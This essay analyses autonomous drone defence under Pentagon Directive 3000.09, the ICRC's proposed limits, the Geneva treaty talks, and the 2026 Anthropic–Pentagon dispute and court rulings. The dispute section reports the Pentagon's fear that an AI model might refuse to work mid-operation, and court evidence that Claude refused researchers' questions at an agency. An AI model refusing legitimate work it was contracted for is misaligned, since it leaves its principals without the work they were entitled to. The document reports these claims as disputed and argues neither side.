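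Human Rights Watch is also concerned about defensive systems. *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes weapons such as the Phalanx and notes that the human operator, if there is one, may have only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. The group's objection is mild when the target is an incoming missile, but serious if those few seconds are the only safeguard against firing on a misidentified aircraft.

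### The quarrel over exceptions

Michael argued against Anthropic's terms because nobody can list in advance everything a military may need. He told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's team granted an exception for the drone swarm almost at once. He said they told him the hypersonic missile might be an exception too, but that he should call them every time he needed one. On the podcast that SecurityWeek quotes, he said they simply granted both.

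Other officials gave different accounts. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei wanted the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. The defence official in The Philadelphia Inquirer's story described an intercontinental ballistic missile and a January meeting, and said Amodei offered to work it out over the phone.

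Anthropic calls these accounts of Amodei's answer "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every contract draft the company proposed would have allowed its models to support "missile defense and similar uses". Michael says that twenty people in the room could confirm his version. An outsider can't settle who said what about the telephone, because the two sides are in a dispute and most of the witnesses are anonymous.

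Anthropic says it was willing to allow missile defence, and Michael says it was willing to allow the laser against the drone swarm. So by Michael's own account, the company had accepted the use in the example that sounds most damaging to its restrictions, in which soldiers die in their beds because of a clause in a contract. Anthropic was also applying a rule rather like Michael's. It called its model too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons in general but still accepted missile defence, which makes sense only if how much error is tolerable depends on what an error would hit.

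They disagreed about the cases that nobody had thought of yet. Michael told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. An official made the same complaint to Albergotti, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Both are plainly right if the alternative is a phone call to a company in San Francisco, because a commander with 90 seconds can't wait for a supplier's legal department.

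But a contract can permit a whole class of uses in advance, such as "missile defense and similar uses", so that nobody has to call for permission each time. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as "similar". A laser against drones above a base would surely fit. An automatic gun against remote-controlled boats full of explosives might. An interceptor that follows a drone home to its crew should not, though a general under attack might disagree. Michael's complaint is therefore weak when the permitted class is clearly defined, but somewhat stronger when it isn't.

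Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted opposite defaults for unclear cases. If a use looked like a fully autonomous weapon and the contract did not mention it, Anthropic's terms forbade it until the parties agreed otherwise, while the Pentagon's allowed it unless a law forbade it. Anthropic's default risks leaving a base without a defence that it turns out to need, and the Pentagon's risks letting a machine do something that nobody had examined. Amodei told CBS News that the Pentagon at one point sent wording that seemed to accept his limits but contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". As he described it, that wording still kept the Pentagon's default.

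A separate question is who should set the limits. Michael argued that the government must have the final say over how its forces use a technology. Amodei replied that a private company may choose what it sells and that the Pentagon could go to a competitor. He conceded that a continuing dispute between a company and the Pentagon is not a good way to settle the matter permanently, and said that Congress should act, but he defended setting limits in the meantime because Congress is slow.

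### From drones to people

Opponents fear that permission to fire at drones will become permission to fire at people. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) considers police forces as well as armies, and warns that autonomous weapons would threaten the rights to life and peaceful assembly. On this view, a weapon first used to protect a barracks from quadcopters might later be used against a crowd.

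How plausible this is depends on which part of the system would have to be adapted for use against people. A gun mounting that can follow a small, erratic drone by camera can probably follow and shoot a running man with modest changes. Identification is harder to adapt, because a classifier trained on the silhouettes and radio signals of drones can't tell whether a man in a field is a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender. Recognising surrender is much harder than telling a drone from a bird, because a person's legal protection can change from one moment to the next while he looks much the same.

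Permission is the easiest thing to carry over to other targets, because a policy that lets machines fire at "uncrewed aerial systems" needs only a few words changed to cover boats or vehicles. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx against missiles, and its fact sheet now also lists drones, slow aircraft and small, fast boats, some of which have people in them. This is only weak evidence that exceptions for automatic fire spread, since a longer list of targets doesn't mean that crews leave the gun in automatic mode against all of them. They can still use manual mode against a boat.

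Automatic attack is also spreading for reasons unrelated to automatic drone defence. Horowitz describes Ukrainian attack drones that continue on their own when jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre, using a library of targets they are allowed to hit. Jamming led to these weapons, and they would exist even if no base had ever installed an automatic laser. A government that refused every exception for drone defence would give up protection for its own troops without doing much to stop the spread of automatic attack.

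For a base, the fear that exceptions will spread is best taken as a reason to write the permission tightly. It can name the site and the kind of target, and require a new decision before anyone adds to either. The fear is more immediate for weapons that go out and search for targets, because changing the target library may be enough to turn a weapon against vehicles into a weapon against the people who walk beside them.

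### Orders that nobody can refuse

Amodei's other worry would remain even if the machines never made a mistake. He observes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of very powerful AI, that even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. Armed drones would have no such limits. He imagines millions or billions of them, strong enough to defeat any army and numerous enough to follow every citizen. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

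He told CBS News that if one person coordinates ten million drones, somebody has to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". He does not rule out democracies building such a fleet, because their enemies may build one. In the essay he suggests more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

Schneider raised a related worry with Horowitz, asking what good the rules are if a defence secretary gives unlawful orders. Horowitz answered that the problem would then be whether the Pentagon obeys the law, not autonomous weapons in particular. He added that a company that expects the Pentagon to break the law should perhaps not do business with it at all. Amodei seems to have the better argument here, because Horowitz's answer overlooks what automation changes. A law against shooting protesters has some effect because soldiers may refuse to shoot. An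 order that needs three technicians instead of a thousand soldiers leaves far fewer people who could refuse or talk to a newspaper.

This worry mainly applies to mobile weapons in very large numbers and has little to do with a laser on a base. Michael's two favourite examples, the laser and the space interceptor, are about as different from those as automatic weapons get. Nobody can seize a country with a fixed weapon that reaches a few kilometres into the sky, and soldiers don't usually refuse to shoot down drones that are about to hit them. A base's laser could be given an illegal order, such as clearing the sky of journalists' drones before troops move in on a demonstration, but people would still have to move in on the demonstrators.

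The Pentagon feared that an AI model would refuse an order. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a contractor that had used Claude in the operation, about the model's role. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail that stopped an operation, and that this would put lives at risk. Anthropic denies that it raised any such concern and says that its contacts with partners were routine and technical. The government's legal case came to centre on the possibility that a supplier's model might refuse to work in the middle of a battle.

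### The blacklisting and the courts

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February 2026 to accept its terms. Anthropic did not, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused.

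In early March, Hegseth based the formal decision on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a federal district court in California struck down the designation made under the law that refers to an "adversary" who might compromise military systems. The court also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the two cases, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

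Anthropic lost in Washington, where on 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

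The evidence before the court was far more about refusal than reliability. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told the judges it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used its models after deployment. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, but the majority still held that the way the company trains Claude could constrain military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists what persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and it resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

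Both rulings therefore concern how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a supplier that sets conditions. They don't address whether AI is fit to identify a drone, whether a machine should be free to shoot at one, or whether an automatic laser is safe.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the judges would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

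On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both are much broader than the two exclusions Amodei had described in February, so nine months into the dispute the two sides still gave different accounts of what Anthropic had refused to do.

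## How policy separates supervised from fully autonomous targeting

American policy takes a middle position between approving every shot and leaving a weapon to itself. A machine may choose targets and fire, but people decide beforehand what it may shoot at, where, for how long, and who can stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, also takes this position, but it wants tighter limits, set by treaty.

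The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers lethal and non-lethal weapons across the Pentagon, but not mines or cyber operations. The Pentagon issued the first version in 2012. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense.

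### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...".

Some autonomous weapons are *operator-supervised*. They must be designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. A Phalanx in automatic mode therefore counts as autonomous even when a sailor supervises it from the control panel.

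A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track and identify objects, alert the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. This rule matches the weak conclusion of the drone argument, that everything may be automatic except the choice of target.

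Even official descriptions blur these distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon with "full autonomy" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, although the directive counts those as autonomous too. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person must approve the target before the weapon fires, which the directive does not require. The statement is true only if the loop includes the commander who decides to switch the weapon on.

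This confusion gives some support to Horowitz's complaint that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" are. The directive's definitions don't use the phrase. Someone who opposes such weapons may mean everything the directive calls autonomous, including a ship's gun supervised by a sailor, or only weapons that nobody supervises. Anthropic's exclusion was similarly unclear, because Amodei spoke of weapons with no human in the loop, which read literally would include supervised guns, yet his company was willing to allow missile defence. A contract that used the directive's terms would at least have made clear whether supervised weapons were excluded.

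### How much human judgment is "appropriate"

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it by hand.

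A commander who switches a laser to automatic at dusk, after an intelligence warning of an attack, may have exercised appropriate judgment over every shot until dawn. That depends on what else might fly past that night and how much he knew about it, which an inspector couldn't learn by examining the laser.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons. The criticism seems fair when applied to this standard, since it is hard to think of a design that would clearly fail it. But a fixed minimum that required a person to approve each target would have forced the Pentagon to give up the automatic mode it has relied on to protect ships since 1980.

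Other parts of the directive are specific enough for testers to check, unlike the word "appropriate". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show clearly what the system is doing and which actions it leaves to the operator.

### The exemption for defending a base

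A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (Emil Michael's post) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before it goes into service, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can restart the review process.

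Automatic base defence escapes this review if it meets all of these conditions:

- operators supervise the weapon and can stop it;
- it selects and engages materiel targets, meaning objects and not people;
- its purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks";
- it protects either a fixed installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

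A weapon off the base, such as a laser on a hill some distance away, also qualifies if a network connects it to the base's defence.

These conditions contain three premises of the argument for automatic drone defence. "Time-critical" refers to the shortage of time, "saturation" to the number of drones, and "materiel" to the claim that the target is only a machine. Officials who want such a defence therefore don't need to persuade the Pentagon to make an exception, because one already exists. They would need a new decision only for automatic fire outside these conditions.

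However, the directive doesn't define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation", so it is unclear whether a single slow quadcopter ten minutes from the fence is time-critical. A drone that only films a base also doesn't fit easily under "attacks", although a commander may have good reasons to want to stop it.

The vagueness of "materiel" is more worrying. The directive leaves its meaning to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms, and the exemption doesn't require the object to be uncrewed, so a helicopter with people in it could count. If a laser shoots one down because its software mistook it for a drone, the directive counts that as an "unintended engagement", which designers must make acceptably rare. But the laser still qualifies for the exemption, which depends only on what its users intend it to hit.

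Three other groups of weapons are exempt from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. The second is supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even when no soldier's life is at stake. The third is autonomous weapons that use "non-lethal, non-kinetic" force against objects, which the directive does not require to be supervised. An automatic jammer would probably qualify, even with nobody operating it. That is reasonable for a jammer that makes drones return home, but less so for one like the system in the 2024 exercise, which cut off a squadron's radios.

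### Testing and law still apply

A base laser that is exempt from senior review must still undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Its software must be retested after changes to check that the safety features still work. Military lawyers must review the purchase, and any later modification, for consistency with domestic and international law. The armed service that buys the laser must train the operators, and whoever authorises or uses it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

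The Pentagon's acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt from senior approval, both before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon in some other way without asking. The base's laser is exempt as a drone defence, but a general who wanted it to fire automatically at trucks during an advance would need senior approval.

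An exempt weapon mainly misses a second review by people above the service that wants it. Those reviewers check, among other things, whether the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which for a base would include helicopters and the town next door. Tests of an exempt weapon should also cover these risks, because the directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. It gives no number, so the service has to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

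A weapon that doesn't qualify for the exemption isn't necessarily banned. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never directly said it isn't deploying them. Both accounts can be true if such weapons need an approval that none is known to have received.

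The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, and an earlier act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### One laser in four modes

A laser the Pentagon buys to protect an overseas base from drones can work in four ways, and the directive treats them differently.

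| Mode | Category in the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Single approval: an operator approves each drone | Semi-autonomous | No |
| (b) Group approval: an operator approves a set of drones | Semi-autonomous if the set counts as a "specific target group"; otherwise autonomous | No, if semi-autonomous or if it meets the base-defence conditions |
| (c) Supervised automatic: the laser fires by itself while an operator watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, if it meets the base-defence conditions |
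| (d) Unattended: the laser fires by itself and nobody watches | Autonomous | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it |

The table treats each mode as a separate weapon. A real laser would probably switch between modes, as the Phalanx does, and the directive classifies the whole weapon. A laser with both single approval and supervised automatic fire is an autonomous weapon even when the crew approves every shot. If its designers also intend it to work unattended, the whole laser has to go to senior review.

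The definitions overlap for **single approval**, although it looks like the easy case. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets by itself, whereas the makers of a semi-autonomous weapon *intend* it to engage only what an operator has selected. A laser that could fire by itself, but whose software waits for someone to press a button, seems to meet both definitions. The wording of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons suggests that intention decides, since the only ones it leaves out are those with a mode "intended" to be autonomous. If so, the two categories may differ only by a software setting or an order. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American attack drone. Its maker, Anduril, advertises it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack.

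Under the directive, **group approval** must cover a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla, and not a general class of targets or a particular model. An operator who approves "the forty drones now on the screen north of the runway" has selected a group. If he approves "every Shahed that comes tonight", he has only described a type, and the laser will select the targets.

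Many real approvals would fall between these two. Ten more drones may join the forty a minute later. Nobody has selected them, so if the laser fires at them too, it has begun to act autonomously. Or the radar may lose a drone behind a hangar and pick up an object a few seconds later, and the software has to judge whether it is the same one. If it gets this wrong, it may apply the approval to a friendly drone. Just Security describes a slower case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide. The directive doesn't specify whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether an operator must have looked at each member of a group before approving the group as a target.

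The answer matters little for a laser defending a base. If the target group is too loosely defined and the laser counts as autonomous, it still escapes senior review as long as an operator can stop it and the other conditions hold. The swarm hunting tanks has no such exemption, so the looseness of "specific target group" matters far more for weapons that go out and attack. The designer of a base laser could in any case avoid most of the problem by tying the approval to a fixed list of tracked objects and cancelling it for any object the sensors lose.

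The base-defence exemption exists for **supervised automatic** fire. The directive requires a design that lets operators intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it sets no minimum time for intervening and no limit on how many lasers one person may watch. A laser with a stop button can therefore count as supervised even if the operator has only two seconds to press it. The better reading is probably that this laser fails the definition because two seconds is not enough to prevent unacceptable damage. On that reading, whether a laser counts as supervised depends on test results rather than on whether it has a stop button.

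Unattended fire requires the three signatures. Michael's sleeping base falls into this category only if the laser's crew is asleep too. The directive is less clear about an operator who has left the panel for ten minutes or is busy with another screen. The laser is still designed for operator supervision, but nobody is supervising it, and the commander is no longer using it in the way that qualified it for the exemption. The directive makes commanders responsible for preventing this, so the people involved in such a lapse would be breaking the rules, but the laser would not become a different kind of weapon.

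Someone who wanted to avoid a review might also argue that an unattended laser uses "non-lethal, non-kinetic" force, since it fires no projectile and the drone has nobody on board. The directive defines neither term and refers readers to a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. A beam that burns through a wing and drops the wreck on whatever is below seems a poor fit for that category. A microwave weapon is harder to classify, because it disables the drone's electronics but the drone still falls.

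### Faster approvals under an old directive

In 2026 the Pentagon and the White House pushed for more AI and faster purchases, while the 2023 directive apparently stayed in force. A January memo called for an "AI-first" fighting force in every part of the department, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That wording concerns how quickly to adopt AI and does not permit weapons to fire without approval. In late March, after the memo, the Congressional Research Service still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update.

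The White House ordered an update to the directive on 5 June, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, the order gave the defence secretary 90 days to revise the directive and told him to review it every year after that to keep up with the technology. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seemed to be public by late November. One may still exist, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of Congress about changes within 30 days, which it can do without publishing them.

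In late September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on reviews and approvals for counter-drone systems. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement of it. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse earlier approvals and test data where they can. If an official doesn't act on a request within 30 days, the applicant notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

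None of this removes the tests or the legal review, and according to the announcement, the memo does not change the existing rules on using counter-drone systems. The four obstacles listed in the announcement (permission to operate on networks, radio frequencies, weapons safety and legal review) do not include the senior review of autonomous weapons. But a base laser supervised by an operator is already exempt from that review. The memo speeds up the safety and legal reviews, which are among the main checks that still apply to such a laser.

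Ten days is probably plenty for legal review of a laser that has passed its tests at one base and is moving to another. It may not be for a laser with a newly trained classifier, and much depends on whether the Pentagon regards new training as a "material change". If it does not, the old safety review would stand even though the software that tells drones from other aircraft has changed. The testing required by the directive should catch this if the testers have enough time.

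Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the corrected copy tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The corrections were modest. They route completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and remove a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel.

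The phrase "risk of inaction" matters more than these changes. It refers to the left-hand side of the inequality in the case for automatic fire, which is the harm from drones that get through while people deliberate. The memo requires officials to record that harm whenever they refuse or hesitate but, as described, doesn't require officials who approve to record the risk of a wrong engagement. Officials respond to what they have to sign, so this will probably shift close decisions towards approval. Vincent connects the memo with a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases and sensitive sites, some of them apparently on surveillance flights. These drones fit worst under an exemption for "attacks", and the aircraft nearby over American soil are mostly civilian.

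A survey published in October 2026 gives some evidence of how well Pentagon projects follow guidance of this kind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ reports that four of the ten said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service. The office that helps to teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo that has less force than a directive. But Directive 3000.09 requires both monitoring and consistency with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, so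 the answers give some reason to doubt that all its written safeguards operate in practice.

The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memo of 30 September in which Hegseth set out a path to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would similarly authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The provision is only in the Senate's bill and may not survive. If it does, a command whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons would also test them. That would speed up learning but make the Pentagon's central test office, which the directive charges with overseeing standards, more important as an outside check.

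### Proposals to redraw the definitions

The Just Security article recommends keeping the three categories but defining them more precisely. Above all, it calls for the Pentagon to explain how narrow a specific target group must be, and what happens if the group breaks up after someone has approved it as a target. It also recommends that the directive cover AI that plans an operation and recommends actions to commanders, which some contractors call "agentic warfare". Such AI does not fire weapons itself, so it is unclear how rules that classify weapons would apply to it.

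CSIS argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or missile that delivers the force. It also argues that the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon should change to include this software.

At a base, the CSIS proposal would shift scrutiny from the laser to the network behind it. The radar, the classifier and the program that assigns drones to effectors would be reviewed together, even if the laser were an old, well-tested model. That makes sense because the classifier is the component that can mistake a helicopter for a drone. The proposal would also cover software that serves several weapons at once, where one error could send a laser, a gun and an interceptor after the same wrong target.

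The present directive lets software find, identify and rank targets without senior review as long as an operator selects them. If the Pentagon counted every such program as an autonomous weapon, a display that only sorts threats for the crew might need three signatures. A workable rule would have to distinguish software that selects targets from software that suggests them. The directive already makes this distinction, so Just Security's narrower fix looks like the better place to start. CSIS is right, though, that testing the weapon without the software that feeds it would miss most of what can go wrong in identification.

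### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC's definition resembles the Pentagon's. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. The weapon does so when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as a shape, a speed or a heat signature. The paper expressly includes the automatic modes of ships' defensive guns but leaves out weapons that lock on to a target somebody has already chosen.

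The ICRC bases its reasoning on the commander's duties under the law of war. He must judge whether an attack distinguishes between military and civilian targets and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. With an autonomous weapon he does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, so he has to assess in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. He can do that only if there are few possible strikes, which is why the ICRC wants limits on how the weapon operates.

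It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For all others, it would set binding limits on the type of target, on duration, scale and area, and on use where civilians are present. It would also require people to supervise the weapon effectively, with time to step in and switch it off.

The ICRC's position barely applies to the laser in single-approval mode, because a person selects each target. It should also not apply to group approval if the operator picks out particular drones, but it would if he approves only a type of drone. An unattended laser would violate the ICRC's requirement for supervision. This is the clearest difference from American policy, which would allow the same laser if senior officials approved it.

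Supervised automatic fire is close to what the ICRC describes as normal practice today. The ICRC notes that most autonomous weapons now in use attack targets such as missiles in places without civilians, that many are fixed in place, and that an operator supervises almost all of them. A laser on a remote base that fires at drones for the length of an attack, while a crew supervises, fits this pattern well. A laser beside a busy town fits it only if the defenders keep civilian aircraft out of range and consider where the wrecks will fall. The American exemption has no comparable condition about civilians and leaves their protection to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

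The limit on targets is more awkward for drone defence. The ICRC's original recommendation, *Autonomous weapons*, suggested confining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things such as warships that are military however they are used. A Shahed meets this definition, but a shop-bought quadcopter becomes a military target only through its use, and the ICRC's 2026 paper warns that general target profiles are poor at recognising this. On a strict reading, the laser could fire automatically at Shaheds but would need approval to fire at the small commercial drones that front-line troops meet most often.

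A base commander would object, with some justification. Mistakenly shooting down a hobbyist's quadcopter destroys only property, and the commander can warn people to keep out of the airspace. The serious error is shooting down an aircraft with people in it, and a rule that excluded anything large enough to carry a person would address that more directly. But that rule would also exclude the larger attack drones, which are about as big as some light aircraft.

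The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover a laser whose software keeps learning during the attack, so that its behaviour changes after testing. It would probably not cover a classifier that engineers had tested and locked against further changes before use, unless nobody could predict how it would behave in fog or against a new type of drone. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, adds that any such system is less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies hack it, feed it false signals and use their own systems against it. This is a good reason to give less weight to results from a test range, and the American directive requires tests against an adaptive enemy out of the same concern.

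### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC's limits have no legal force of their own. They could most obviously become law through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 through a formal group of government experts. The group was discussing a draft text in 2025, according to Just Security, but its members still disagreed about definitions.

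Whether the new rules would cover the laser depends largely on how they define "autonomous" and "lethal". The Pentagon and the ICRC both define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself, and under that definition the rules would cover supervised automatic fire. A narrower definition, limited to weapons outside human control, would cover only the unattended mode. Because the talks concern *lethal* autonomous weapons, a government could also argue that a laser used against uncrewed aircraft isn't lethal, which would exempt automatic drone defence altogether. Like General Murray's "non-lethal" decision, that argument assumes that the target has been correctly identified.

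At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

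The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Over the next two years, the expert group is to develop an instrument, which may or may not be a binding protocol, and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

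Both reactions are understandable. After more than ten years of talks, the members have agreed to draft something. But in October a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states behind it by the ICRC's count. Even that support could not produce a mandate for a treaty in a forum where each member has a veto. The General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters could negotiate there instead, but the states with the most advanced weapons would be free to stay out.

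The Geneva result changes nothing for the base laser before 2028. In all four modes, the laser remains subject to the rules of the country that owns it and to the existing law of war, which binds its users whatever its software does. If a treaty followed the ICRC's proposals, a country that joined would have to keep a person watching the laser whenever it fires by itself. In the United States, three officials can still allow it to fire without anyone watching, unless the update to Directive 3000.09 changes this.

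## Whether a human decision takes too long

Some simple arithmetic shows when human approval is what holds up a drone defence, as the case for firing without it assumes.

### The time available

Suppose the sensors detect a drone at range *R*, and the defence must stop it before it comes within a minimum safe range *r*. If the drone flies straight in at speed *v*, the defenders have

*T* = (*R* − *r*) / *v*

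The minimum safe range is greater than zero because a drone that breaks up just outside a barracks can still injure the people inside.

In a hypothetical case, sensors detect a large group of drones at 3 kilometres, the last safe shot is at 500 metres, and the drones fly at 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour). The defenders have 2,500 / 50 = 50 seconds to stop them. A person needs 8 seconds to decide on each target and can decide on the next one during a shot. Each shot takes 4 seconds and always hits.

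If the person approves each target separately, the first shot starts after 8 seconds, the next after 16, and so on. The fifth shot ends at 44 seconds. The sixth would end at 52, which is two seconds too late, so the defence stops five drones. Four more effectors would not change this, because the same person would still have to approve each target.

With group approval, the person takes 8 seconds to decide on the whole set. The remaining 42 seconds are enough for ten shots from each effector. Software that decides on all the tracks at once in half a second leaves time for twelve shots each.

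| Arrangement | Drones stopped with one effector | With five effectors |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | 5 | 5 |
| A person approves the group once | 10 | 50 |
| Software decides on all tracks | 12 | 60 |

General Murray was therefore right that approving each target separately can limit how many drones a defence stops. With five effectors, it leaves them idle for most of the time they could be firing. Software would stop 55 more drones than separate approval, but group approval would stop 45 more and still leave the decision to a person. A sixth effector would make up the other ten. More operators would also help. Five operators with one effector each could stop 25 drones even with separate approvals, as long as no two of them chose the same target.

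Software can also rank a group of drones for the operator. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error which drones to stop first. It is meant to give operators a ranked list of targets, which they can approve or change, and not to control the defence by itself. If operators can approve the whole list at once, they only have to make one decision.

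### When one approval is still too slow

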